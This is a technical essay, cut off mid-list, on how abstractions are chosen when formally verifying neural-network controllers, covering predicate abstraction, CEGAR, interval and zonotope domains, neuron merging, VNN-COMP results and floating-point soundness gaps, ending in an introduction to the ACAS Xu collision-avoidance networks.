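# Who chooses the abstraction when a learned controller is formally verified

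## What a verifier proves about a controller, and where the abstraction enters

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a stated requirement in every case the requirement covers, whereas testing examines only the cases someone tries. Engineers developed the methods for hardware, communication protocols and ordinary programs, and researchers now also apply them to learned controllers. A controller, or policy, is a function that maps the current state of a system, or a sensor reading of it, to an action. In a learned controller, the function is usually a neural network whose behaviour comes from training, often from reinforcement learning, in which the network adjusts to rewards it collects by trial and error.

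A proof about such a controller is almost always about an abstraction, a simplified model of the network and its surroundings that treats many states as one. The full system has too many states to examine one by one, and often infinitely many. A person or a program has to choose which states to merge, and a poor choice can make it impossible to prove that a safe controller is safe.

### One decision or a whole run

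A controller and its environment form a closed loop, in which each action changes the state and the controller picks its next action based on the new state. A safety property of the closed loop is the claim that no run from a given set of start states ever reaches an unsafe state.

A vehicle moves along a track with eleven positions, x = 0, 1, …, 10. At each step, the controller moves it one position to the right if x ≤ 6 or x = 8, and otherwise leaves it where it is. Every run starts at x ≤ 2, and positions with x ≥ 9 are unsafe. Every run therefore moves to 7 and stops there, so the closed loop is safe. The controller still has a flaw, because it would move the vehicle from 8 into the unsafe zone, but no run reaches 8.

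Whether the flaw matters depends on what the verifier checks. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) divides the field on this basis into step-wise and multi-step verification. Step-wise verification takes a network f, a set X of inputs and a set Y of forbidden outputs, and looks for an x in X with f(x) in Y. Multi-step verification takes a set of start states and an unsafe set, and must prove that from every start state s₀, the state s_t is outside the unsafe set at every time t ≥ 0.

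Either check can pass when the other fails. The step-wise requirement "never move right at 8" fails on the track, although every run is safe. The requirement "never move right at 9 or 10" holds, but it would also hold for a controller that moves right at every position up to 8, which would carry the vehicle from 2 to 9 in seven steps. Most existing tools handle single decisions. Marzari and colleagues list three methods that verify whole runs in their survey's table, and they found no standard benchmarks for that kind of verification. Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) had also observed, in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, that most work on neural networks concerns single calls, as in image classification.

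### Merging states without missing a danger

On the track, a computer could follow every run. It cannot do this when positions, speeds and angles are real-valued, so the verifier has to work with blocks of states. *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, 2000) uses existential abstraction to build these blocks. A block is a start block if at least one state in it is a start state. Block B has a transition to block C if at least one state in B steps to at least one state in C.

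Under this rule, every real run corresponds to a path through the blocks. The abstraction is therefore an over-approximation, because it allows every behaviour of the model it simplifies and possibly more. If no path leads from a start block to a block containing an unsafe state, then no real run reaches an unsafe state. Over-approximation thus makes the method sound, which means it never declares an unsafe model safe.

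But some paths through the blocks correspond to no run. Suppose the blocks come from two predicates (yes-or-no questions about the state), "x ≥ 9" and "x ≥ 5". No number is both at least 9 and below 5, so there are three blocks: {0,…,4}, {5,…,8} and {9, 10}. Position 4 steps to 5, so there is a transition from the first block to the second. Position 8 steps to 9, so there is a transition from the second to the third. Together they make a path from the start states to the unsafe ones. A real vehicle would have to enter the middle block at 5 and leave it from 8, but it never gets from 5 to 8. The path exists because 5 and 8 share a block, and it makes the proof fail. Clarke and colleagues call such a path a spurious counterexample.

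With "x ≥ 8" in place of "x ≥ 5" the proof goes through.

| Predicates | Blocks | Path to an unsafe block | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 9 | {0,…,8}, {9, 10} | {0,…,8} → {9, 10} | no proof |
| x ≥ 9, x ≥ 5 | {0,…,4}, {5,…,8}, {9, 10} | {0,…,4} → {5,…,8} → {9, 10} | no proof |
| x ≥ 9, x ≥ 8 | {0,…,7}, {8}, {9, 10} | none | proof |

The controller and the track are the same in all three rows.

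### Predicate abstraction

Predicate abstraction groups states by which of a chosen set of predicates they satisfy. It dates to 1997, when Graf and Saidi's *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS* showed how to build the abstract model automatically from given predicates. Given predicates φ₁, …, φₗ, an abstract state is a conjunction that fixes the truth values of some or all of them. To find what can follow an abstract state, their tool used the theorem prover PVS to try to prove, for each φᵢ, that it must hold after the step or that its negation must. If neither proof succeeded, the tool left the value of φᵢ open. A failed proof attempt therefore made the abstraction coarser but never unsound.

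Graf recalls on her home page that there was no SMT solver at the time. An SMT solver is a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution, and it now commonly does the work that PVS did then. For a neural controller on the track, one of the queries would be: is there an x between 5 and 8 at which the network outputs "right" and x + 1 ≥ 9? That is a question about a single decision. A proof about whole runs thus contains many step-wise checks, potentially one for every pair of blocks, and even one such check is NP-hard for the usual piecewise-linear networks. (Researchers who keep only the transitions that a given policy takes speak of policy predicate abstraction.)

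The computation required also explains why people don't supply every predicate they can think of, since each new one can double the number of blocks. Graf and Saidi tried their method on a retransmission protocol from Philips, using 19 predicates, which allow about half a million combinations of answers. The tool found 475 reachable abstract states and 685 transitions, and took five hours on a workstation of the day. Earlier proofs of the protocol had required people to supply strong auxiliary facts by hand.

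The user supplied the predicates and redefined them when a proof failed. The tool offered a starting set, taken from the elementary conditions in the program's guards (the "if" parts of its transitions) and in the property to be proved. This method works on the track because the controller's rule contains "x ≤ 6" and "x = 8", the property contains "x ≥ 9", and these three predicates put 8 in a block of its own. But the method depends on a rule that someone can read. A trained network has weights instead of guards, and the condition "x = 8" isn't written anywhere in them. Learned controllers therefore largely lack the most natural source of predicates for ordinary programs.

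### Abstract interpretation

Graf and Saidi presented their method as an application of abstract interpretation, the general theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot had published in 1977. Abstract interpretation means running a program, or a network, on abstract descriptions of sets of values instead of on single values. The available descriptions make up the abstract domain. They may be combinations of some predicates, or they may be intervals or other geometric shapes.

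Two functions connect the domain to the concrete states. The function γ takes an abstract value a to the set of states it describes. The function α takes a set S of states to the most precise abstract value that covers S. The formal requirement, known as a Galois connection, is that

α(S) ≤ a exactly when S ⊆ γ(a),

where ≤ orders abstract values from more to less precise. If F(S) is the set of states that can follow S in one step, then the most precise sound step on abstract values is α(F(γ(a))): unpack the description, take the step, and describe the result again. An analysis starts from the description of the start states and keeps adding successors until nothing changes. Then it compares the outcome with the safe set.

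With intervals, the analysis of the track starts at [0, 2] and grows one position at a time to [0, 7], where it stops because the controller stays put at 7. That interval contains no unsafe position, and nobody had to think of the number 8. The analysis fails almost at once with a domain that records only whether a number is negative, zero or positive, an example Cousot uses elsewhere for whole numbers, because "positive" covers 9 and 10 as well as 1. The interval proof also depends on tight bounds on the controller's output. If the analysis of a network could not rule out a move to the right at 7, the interval would grow to include 8 and then 9, and the proof would fail.

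A failure of this sort does not show that the controller is unsafe. *Partial Completeness of Abstract Fixpoint Checking* (Cousot, 2000) analyses an algorithm that answers either "true" or "I don't know". The introductory page *Abstract Interpretation* explains that, because of undecidability, no general tool can always finish, catch every error and avoid all false alarms. Some tools used in industry have few or no false alarms for particular families of programs and properties.

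### Which predicates are enough

The concept of an inductive invariant explains exactly how "x ≥ 5" and "x ≥ 8" differ. An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains every start state and that no step leaves. If it contains no unsafe state, it proves safety, because every run starts inside the set and never leaves. Ranzato's *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) traces this style of proof through Floyd and Naur back to Turing.

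The fact behind the example is this. *A finite set of predicates can prove safety exactly when some Boolean combination of them (built with "and", "or" and "not") is an inductive invariant that excludes the unsafe states.*

The proof uses the fact that Boolean combinations of the predicates describe exactly the unions of blocks.

Suppose first that the abstraction proves safety. Let J be the union of all blocks reachable from the start blocks. J contains every start state. If a state s in J steps to t, then the block of s has a transition to the block of t, so the block of t is also reachable and t lies in J. No reachable block contains an unsafe state, so J contains none.

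Now suppose that a union of blocks J is an inductive invariant that excludes the unsafe states. Every start block contains a start state, which lies in J, and so the whole block lies in J. If a block B lies in J and has a transition to C, then some state in B steps to some state c in C. No step leaves J, so c lies in J, and with it the whole of C. Step by step, every reachable block lies in J, and none of them contains an unsafe state. ∎

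On the track, an invariant must contain 0 to 7, because runs visit those positions. It must exclude 9 and 10, and also 8, because 8 steps to 9, so only {0,…,7} qualifies. The predicate "x ≥ 8" alone is enough to express that set. Without it, "x ≥ 9" cannot express the set, whether paired with "x ≥ 5" or any other single threshold. The same reasoning applies to the other domains. Intervals can express the set as [0, 7], but signs cannot, because 7 and 8 are both positive. Ranzato proves the general version for any domain in which every set of states has a best description, and Cousot had proved a closely related theorem in 2000.

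Cousot concluded that if an abstraction of a system with infinitely many states works only when it contains an invariant, then finding it "always boils down to making a full correctness proof", and some human help is ultimately necessary, apart from special cases. This seems right about what automation can guarantee, but it is less damaging to the everyday use of predicates than it sounds. As Graf and Saidi had already pointed out, supplying useful predicates is easier than supplying the invariant, because the tool works out when the predicates hold. Three predicates can have as many as 256 distinct Boolean combinations, and the user need not know which of them is the invariant, but must supply predicates from which one can be built.

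### Letting failed proofs choose

When Clarke and colleagues wrote in 2000, abstraction was, in their words, "typically a manual process, often requiring considerable creativity". Their alternative was counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, which built on earlier work by Robert Kurshan. The loop has three steps:

1. Build an initial abstraction from the conditions in the program.
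2. Check it. If no path reaches an unsafe block, the property holds. If there is such a path, follow it in the original model. A path that some real run follows is a real violation, and the loop reports it.
3. If the path is spurious, split a block so that the path disappears, and return to step 2.

With "x ≥ 9" as the only predicate, the track's blocks are {0,…,8} and {9, 10}, and the abstraction has a path from the first to the second. In the original model, the start states 0, 1 and 2 step to 1, 2 and 3, none of which is 9 or more, so the path is spurious. A new predicate comes from working backwards from the unsafe condition to the states that satisfy "x ≥ 9" one step later. Where the controller moves right, x + 1 ≥ 9 has to hold, so x ≥ 8, and the only such position is 8. Where it stays, x ≥ 9 has to hold already, which gives 9 and 10. Together these states are {8, 9, 10}, or "x ≥ 8".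 Adding that predicate separates 8 from the positions below it, and the next check succeeds.

Another step backwards from "x ≥ 8" yields {8, 9, 10} again, because 7 stays at 7. The backward computation therefore stops, and the remaining states, {0,…,7}, are the invariant. Cousot describes the same calculation in general form. It starts with the safe states, discards those with a successor outside the set, repeats this until nothing changes, and then checks that the start states are still there.

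Backward computation is only one way to choose the split. Clarke and colleagues look at the block where the spurious path breaks off and sort its states into those that real runs reach along the path (here 0, 1 and 2), those with a step into the next block (here 8), and the rest (3 to 7). Any split that separates {0, 1, 2} from {8} removes the path. Splitting at "x ≥ 5" does this, but it produces the failed abstraction in the middle row of the table, which has a new and longer spurious path. Clarke and colleagues prove that finding the split that adds the fewest blocks is NP-hard, so their program uses a heuristic that separates the reached states from all the others in the block. On the track, that rule cuts off {0, 1, 2}, then 3, then 4, and so on up to 7. It needs six refinements and ends with eight blocks, whereas the backward computation needed one refinement and ended with three. When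 the loop is automated, whoever writes the splitting rule therefore makes part of the choice of abstraction.

The loop must end for a finite model, since a block with a single state cannot be split. With infinitely many states, it may never end. Two leading model checkers of the time had failed to verify a Fujitsu multimedia processor with about 500 registers. On the same design, the program that ran this loop abstracted 144 variables, refined the abstraction three times and found a bug that earlier checks had missed.

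### The choices no refinement corrects

So far we have taken the track, the controller's inputs and the unsafe zone as given, but they are also choices. Unlike the earlier choices, they are modelling assumptions, which are choices about what the system or its world is like that the proof depends on but does not check.

The proof with "x ≥ 9" and "x ≥ 8" remains valid in each of the following cases, but the vehicle comes to harm. A gust of wind might push the vehicle from 7 to 8, after which the controller moves it to 9. The position sensor might read 6 once when the vehicle is at 7, so that the vehicle moves to 8 and then, after a correct reading, to 9. The vehicle might have momentum and be unable to stop within one position, while the model has no state variable for speed. Or the track might already be dangerous at 7, and someone drew the unsafe zone too small.

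If the predicates over a fixed model are poorly chosen, the proof fails, and the user knows that something is missing because the verifier returns a spurious counterexample or no verdict. A poor modelling assumption does not show up in the output, because the verifier returns a valid proof about the wrong system. CEGAR cannot detect this mistake, because it tests each counterexample against the same model.

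An engineer can move an assumption into the model. If the model allows a gust at any position where the controller stays, the run 7 → 8 → 9 becomes a real counterexample. No inductive invariant then excludes the unsafe states, so no choice of predicates gives a proof, and the failure now gives information about the controller. The wider model still rests on assumptions, such as that a gust moves the vehicle by only one position. Marzari and colleagues list this reliance on assumptions among the open problems of the field. Most methods assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, while deployed systems face disturbances and changing conditions. It is unsettled whether a guarantee should apply to the policy, to one closed loop, or to a whole set of possible environments.

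In practice the two kinds of choice can be hard to tell apart. The hardware description of the Fujitsu processor was originally about 61,500 lines long, and Fujitsu's engineers reduced it by hand to about 10,600 before Clarke and colleagues ran their automatic loop. The reduction was an abstraction if it kept every behaviour of the chip, and a proof about the smaller design then also holds for the original. If it dropped some behaviour, it was a modelling assumption, and the proof covers only the smaller design.

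## Bounding a single network decision: intervals, zonotopes and merged neurons

The interval proof on the track needed bounds on the controller's output tight enough to rule out a move to the right at 7. For a neural controller, this means bounding the network's output over a whole set of inputs. Any slack in those bounds carries over into the next step, and Marzari and colleagues note in their survey that it grows with the number of steps.

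A typical network alternates between affine steps, which take weighted sums of the incoming values and add constants, and activation steps, which apply a fixed function to each value separately. The most common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. Abstract interpretation pushes a set of inputs through the network one operation at a time. Each operation needs a rule, called an abstract transformer, that takes a description of the values before the operation and produces a description that covers every possible value after it. Tool developers usually write these rules by hand, although researchers have begun using language models to write them.

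### One network in three domains

An example network has one input x, two hidden neurons a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x), and the output y = a + b. For any x, at least one of the hidden neurons is 0, so y equals |x|. The requirement is that y ≤ 1.5 for every x in [−1, 1], which holds because y never exceeds 1 on that interval.

An interval analysis keeps a lower and an upper bound for each value. From x in [−1, 1], it derives that a and b both lie in [0, 1], and adding the bounds puts y in [0, 2], which is too wide to prove the limit of 1.5. y can't reach 2, because x would have to be 1 to make a = 1 and −1 to make b = 1. The analysis misses this because intervals don't record that a and b depend on the same x. The block {5,…,8} on the track failed in the same way.

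Zonotopes do keep such a record. A zonotope writes every value as a constant plus multiples of shared noise terms, each ranging over [−1, 1]. Here x is a single noise term ε. If the input z of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then ReLU(z) lies in the band from λz to λ(z − l), where λ = u/(u − l). With l = −1 and u = 1, the band runs from z/2 to z/2 + 1/2. The analysis covers the band by giving each neuron a noise term of its own:

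a = 1/4 + ε/2 + ε₁/4

b = 1/4 − ε/2 + ε₂/4

y = a + b = 1/2 + ε₁/4 + ε₂/4

The two ε/2 terms cancel, which leaves y in [0, 1], the exact range.

A third domain bounds each neuron from below and above with two linear functions. In this example the upper bounds are a ≤ (x + 1)/2 and b ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them gives a + b ≤ 1, so the limit of 1.5 follows again.

The richer domains are sometimes less precise than intervals. Taken on its own, the zonotope for a allows values down to −1/2, which no ReLU can output, whereas the interval has the correct lower bound of 0. Many tools therefore combine several domains.

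### Splitting the input

Interval analysis can also prove the limit if it splits the input range at 0. For x in [−1, 0], a is 0 and b lies in [0, 1]. For x in [0, 1], a lies in [0, 1] and b is 0. Both pieces give y in [0, 1].

| Description of the values | Upper bound on y | Proves y ≤ 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 2 | no |
| Zonotopes | 1 | yes |
| Linear bounds | 1 | yes |
| Intervals, input split at 0 | 1 | yes |

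Any cut between −0.5 and 0.5 is good enough for this limit, because a cut at s > 0 leaves the piece [−1, s], on which intervals give an upper bound of 1 + s. With a cut at 0.8, the tool would have to cut again. Refinement can thus replace a richer domain, but it produces more pieces and needs a rule for placing the cuts. If every input range is halved, the number of pieces doubles with each additional input. A controller with 5 inputs then gives 32 pieces, and a small colour image with 3,072 input values gives 2^3,072, which is far too many to check.

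When bounds stay too loose, an analyst can also try to prove a coarser property. Marzari, Mastroeni and Farinelli (2025), in *Advancing Neural Network Verification through Hierarchical Safety Abstract Interpretation*, describe a road-sign classifier whose score for "stop" lies in [1, 3] and whose score for "yield" lies in [2, 4]. The intervals overlap, so the analysis can't determine which sign the classifier will choose. If the analyst has grouped both signs under "critical safety signs", the analysis can still prove that the answer stays within the group. This weaker property is useful only if confusing the two signs is tolerable. Marzari et al. acknowledge that the grouping depends on the analyst's judgement.

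### From AI2 to the verification competition

*AI2* (Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, 2018) brought this kind of analysis to image-classifying networks, mainly with zonotopes. *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2019) introduced DeepPoly, which keeps an interval and linear bounds for each neuron. A related family of tools, beginning with CROWN, also uses linear bounds and now dominates the field.

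α-CROWN, a later member of the family, leaves part of the abstraction to an optimiser. If the input z of a ReLU can have either sign, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, and the best α depends on the rest of the network. For example, ReLU(x) − x/2 has a true minimum of 0 on [−1, 1]. Replacing ReLU(x) with the lower bound αx gives (α − 1/2)x, whose minimum is −|α − 1/2|. Both α = 0 and α = 1 give −1/2, while α = 1/2 gives the exact answer. In a large network, α-CROWN searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, much as training searches for good weights. Every slope it tries gives a sound bound, so a poor search makes the result less precise but still valid.

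Branch-and-bound tools split a query into cases, bound each case, and split again wherever the bounds are inconclusive. They can split the input range or fix the sign of a neuron's input. In the |x| network, fixing the sign of a's input is the same as splitting x at 0. Once every sign in a ReLU network is fixed, the network is linear, so a tool that can get through all the cases always reaches an answer, but with k undecided neurons there may be 2ᵏ cases.

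The annual VNN-COMP competition tests how well these methods work in practice, running all tools on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best tools were converging on linear bounds computed on graphics processors, combined with branch-and-bound. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) confirms this. The winner was again α,β-CROWN, the current tool of the CROWN family, with 2,344 of a possible 2,400 points in the main track. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. One set of 186 queries concerns collision-avoidance networks for aircraft. Verifiers originally took between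 seconds and days on each of these, and some never finished. The competition allows 116 seconds.

Vibecheck came second with 2,278.6 points. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines linear bounds, zonotopes, another domain called star sets, and exact solving. The organisers recorded no wrong answers from it.

SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives an idea of how much splitting contributes. It searches for a counterexample with gradient steps, then tries linear bounds with and without optimised slopes, and gives up if those fail. It found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85 percent of the winner's number, but proved only 544 properties, about 27 percent. The comparison is rough because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in fewer benchmarks, but it suggests that most of the proofs need refinement and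 most of the counterexamples do not. Agate, an early tool that used plain intervals and cut the input range, proved 254 properties.

People still make some of these choices by hand. The NNV team at Vanderbilt University adapts its tool's method to each benchmark, starting with a coarse approximation and moving to finer ones if the proof fails. The organisers list reducing such tuning among their ideas for future editions.

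Nearly all of these queries concern single decisions, but the cersyve benchmark turns a question about whole runs into a query about a single network, which combines a controller, the dynamics of its environment and a learned safety certificate. A verifier then checks whether the certificate describes a set of states that the system cannot leave in one step, which is the core condition for an inductive invariant. The tasks have only two to six state variables, but the query covers the entire bounded state space rather than a small neighbourhood of one input.

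### Choosing the network to suit the domain

Whether a proof succeeds depends on how a network computes its function as well as on the function itself. The network

y′ = 1 − ReLU(1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x))

also equals |x| on [−1, 1]. Intervals put the argument of the outer ReLU in [−1, 1], the ReLU cuts this to [0, 1], and y′ therefore lies in [0, 1]. The limit of 1.5 is now provable with intervals and without any splitting. The opposite is possible too. VNN-COMP's Relusplitter benchmark consists partly of networks that a program has rewritten so that they compute the same function but are harder to verify. The program does this by creating more neurons whose sign is undecided.

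The rewritten |x| network is exact on [−1, 1] but not on smaller ranges. For x in [−0.1, 0.1], interval analysis gives an upper bound of 0.2, twice the true maximum. No further rewriting can remove this factor. Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, recall an earlier finding that for some convex functions of one variable, no ReLU network makes interval analysis exact. The function |x| is one of them.

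*If a ReLU network computes |x| near 0, then interval analysis on [−s, s] gives an upper bound of at least 2s for every small enough s.*

Consider inputs in [−s, t], where s and t are small and not negative. The claim is that each neuron's upper bound is its value at x = 0 plus a fixed non-negative combination of s and t, and that its lower bound is the same value minus such a combination. This holds for the input x itself, and affine steps preserve it. There are three cases for a ReLU. If its input at x = 0 is positive, the whole small interval is positive and the ReLU changes nothing. If the input is negative, the output is 0. If the input is exactly 0, the interval has the form [−p, q] with p and q at least 0, and the ReLU turns it into [0, q]. The form survives in every case, so the upper bound on the output is cs + dt for some fixed numbers c and d. Soundness on [−s, 0] requires c ≥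 1, because |x| reaches s there, and soundness on [0, t] likewise requires d ≥ 1. On [−s, s] the bound is therefore at least 2s, although the true maximum is s. ∎

*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves two results about classification. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true specification over these points that interval analysis cannot establish. The second result is stronger but applies only to networks with a single hidden layer. For any radius α < 1, there is a set of on the order of 1/α points, a distance of 2 apart, that interval analysis cannot prove any such network classifies robustly within radius α. Regions of that radius around the points do not touch, so the obstacle lies in the analysis and the architecture, not in the classification task.

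These theorems are compatible with an earlier one that seems to contradict them. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2020) proved in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* that for every continuous function on a bounded region and every tolerance, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds that are correct to within the tolerance on every box of inputs. Their theorem starts with a function and builds a network for it, as deep as necessary, whereas the three-point theorem starts with a network, and the specification that defeats the analysis can depend on that network. The 2020 theorem also allows a small error, while the factor of 2 for |x| applies to networks that compute the function exactly, and on tiny intervals it amounts to a tiny absolute error.

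An existence theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network. Interval-based training methods favour such networks by penalising the worst output that a network's interval bounds allow. The 2026 competition included six image classifiers trained with one such method, MTL-IBP. The figures below are for its standard-width networks. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved that changing each pixel by up to the given amount cannot alter the class.

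| Images and allowed change | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% |

Training for provability thus helps, but the gap remains wide. These figures come from a verifier much stronger than intervals alone, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, and it still ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries across all six networks. In the two CIFAR-10 rows, the larger guarantee also comes with lower ordinary accuracy.

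### Limits of richer domains

More precise domains reduce these limits but don't remove them. Baader and colleagues compared the common convex relaxations, which replace the possible values of neurons with a convex set. They found that more precise relaxations make exact analysis possible for more functions of one variable. But for functions of several variables that are convex, monotone and piecewise linear, even the most precise relaxation that treats each neuron separately can't give an exact analysis, however the network is built.

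The maximum of two numbers is a function of this kind. For u and v in [0, 1], the network v + ReLU(u − v) computes it. Since u − v lies in [−1, 1], the tightest linear upper bound on the ReLU in terms of its input is (u − v + 1)/2. At u = v = 1, this bound allows an output of 1.5, although the true maximum is 1.

Treating u, v and the neuron jointly would fix this example. Multi-neuron relaxations do something similar by constraining groups of neurons together. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that these relaxations also face a "universal convex barrier" that no amount of computation removes.

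A two-layer network shows how restricting an analysis to convex sets can loosen its bounds. The first layer again computes a = ReLU(x) and b = ReLU(−x) for x in [−1, 1], and the second computes a − ReLU(a − b). Since a − b = x, the output is always 0. The possible pairs (a, b) form two line segments, from (0, 0) to (1, 0) and from (0, 0) to (0, 1). Any convex set that contains both segments also contains the point (½, ½), for which the output would be ½. An analysis that passes only a convex set from the first layer to the second therefore cannot prove an upper bound below ½, however precisely it analyses each layer.

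Splitting x at 0 solves the problem, because on each half the pairs form a single segment, which is convex. This agrees with the positive half of the 2024 result, that multi-neuron relaxations become complete if the verifier may divide the input into convex pieces or rewrite the network into an equivalent one. The best competition tools rely on splitting for the same reason. If a tool can split and has enough time, the choice of domain for a ReLU network mostly determines how much work a proof takes. If it cannot split, there is a fixed limit on what it can prove.

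### Merging neurons and undoing the merge

The methods so far keep the network and simplify the sets of values. Another approach is to replace the network with a simpler one and refine it by CEGAR. Pulina and Tacchella made an early attempt at this in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010). They kept all the neurons but replaced the smooth activation function with a staircase of intervals, and made the steps finer when a counterexample turned out to be spurious.

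Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2020), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, made the network smaller instead. Their method groups neurons by whether a larger value raises or lowers the output, merges neurons within the same group, and sets the weights so that the merged network's output is never below the original's. Any upper limit that holds for the merged network therefore holds for the original. If the verifier finds a counterexample in the merged network, the method runs the same input through the original. If the original's output stays within the limit, the method undoes some merges and runs the verifier again.

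*Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) shows with a small example that merging neurons can be unsound if each merged connection is given the interval that spans the original weights. In the example, an input feeds two hidden neurons, which feed one output, and every weight is 1, so input 1 produces output 2. When the hidden neurons are merged this way, each connection gets the interval [1, 1], and the merged network outputs 1 instead of 2.

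Their remedy is to multiply the weights leaving a merged neuron by the number of neurons in it. If n neurons have values v₁, …, vₙ ≥ 0 and outgoing weights w₁, …, wₙ, the next layer receives w₁v₁ + … + wₙvₙ. This sum equals n times the average value times a weighted average of the weights, which lies between the smallest and largest weight. A merged neuron that can take the average value can therefore reproduce the sum if its outgoing weight ranges from n times the smallest weight to n times the largest. In another of their examples, the weights 7, 8, 10 and 11 between two merged pairs become the interval [14, 22]. The result is an interval neural network, whose weights are ranges. For every input, its possible outputs include the original network's output.

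For the |x| network, merging a and b gives an incoming weight in [−1, 1] and an outgoing weight of 2. The merged output can reach 2 for x in [−1, 1], so the limit of 1.5 again can't be proved. The verifier might return x = 1 as a counterexample, but the original network outputs 1 for that input, so the counterexample is spurious. Undoing the merge makes the proof possible again.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal tested their method on the collision-avoidance networks, using mixed-integer linear programming to compute the output ranges. Merging fewer neurons gave tighter ranges but took longer. For the same number of merged neurons, the range also varied noticeably depending on which neurons they merged, and they left open how best to group them. Choosing an abstraction therefore involves more than choosing its size, as it did for predicates on the track, where "x ≥ 5" and "x ≥ 8" gave the same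 number of blocks.

A newer proposal starts from the observation that verifiers contain bugs. In the 2026 competition the organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, which came fourth. A verifier can back its verdict with a proof that a small independent program checks, but such proofs may grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, suggest proving the property for a merged network, which should need a shorter proof. The complete argument has two parts:

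- a proof that the merged network satisfies the property;
- a proof that if the merged network satisfies it, so does the original.

Their loop first verifies the merged network without recording a proof. It tries to produce both parts only if that verification succeeds, and it refines the network if either attempt fails or if a counterexample is spurious.

The merging method comes from CORA, a verification toolbox from the Technical University of Munich. CORA removes neurons with similar bounds and adds an interval to the next layer that covers everything they could have contributed. In the |x| network, removing both neurons leaves the output interval [0, 1] + [0, 1] = [0, 2], so merging here is equivalent to using interval analysis for the removed neurons. These bounds depend on the chosen set of inputs, so CORA's smaller network can replace the original only on that set, whereas an interval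 neural network can replace it on all inputs. Elboher and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and leave the evaluation for later, so the saving in proof size is expected but has not yet been measured. VNN-COMP's organisers hope eventually to require proofs from every tool that declares a property true.

### Real numbers in the proof, floating point in the machine

All the calculations above use real numbers. Computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after nearly every operation, so the result of a sum can depend on its order. In 32-bit floating point, the next representable number after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. Adding 1 to 16,777,216 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives the correct result, 1.

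The competition ran into this problem in 2025, when some counterexamples violated a property on one machine and satisfied it on another. Allowing a tolerance of one millionth made two tools swap places in the ranking. For 2026 the organisers standardised the software that runs the networks and required the inputs of counterexamples to meet the specification exactly. A counterexample whose output violates the property only within a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ earns full points, but it cannot overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues admit that the reference computation also has finite precision, so it may differ from the real-number function that many verifiers analyse.

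An attacker can turn this difference into a violation. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) constructs misclassified inputs for image classifiers within regions that a verifier had declared safe. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) presents networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order and precision of its operations, and misbehave depending on what they detect. All the verifiers tested in that paper were vulnerable.

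Careful rounding inside the verifier does not solve this. An interval analysis that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up encloses the true real-number output, which is 1 in the sum above, but the deployed network may still output 0. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish bounding the ideal output from bounding what the machine computes, and they argue that the latter is much harder computationally. Splitting the input doesn't help either, because it tightens the bounds around the real-number function. No refinement can correct the modelling assumption that the network computes in real arithmetic.

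An engineer can include rounding error in the model, as with the gust of wind on the track, by widening every interval by the largest error that any order of operations could cause. The proof then holds for the arithmetic the machine actually performs, but the bounds are looser. For the sum above, the standard error bound is about 4, so the widened interval runs from roughly −3 to 5. It contains both possible outputs, 0 and 1, but is too wide to prove a limit of 1.5.

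## Aircraft collision avoidance: input regions drawn by engineers

The collision-avoidance networks in the competition come from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn away from other traffic. Its developers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with given probabilities. They assigned penalties to near-collisions and to alerts, and computed the expected penalty of every advisory at every point of a grid. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as five tables, one for each previous advisory, with nearly 90 million encounter states in each.

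The tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. The prototype replaced them with 45 networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total. Each network covers one of the five previous advisories and one of nine values of τ, the time in seconds until the two aircraft lose their vertical separation. It has 300 ReLU neurons in six layers. Its five inputs describe the encounter between the aircraft carrying the system (the ownship) and the other aircraft (the intruder) as seen from above:

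- ρ, the distance between them;
- θ, the direction of the intruder relative to the ownship's heading;
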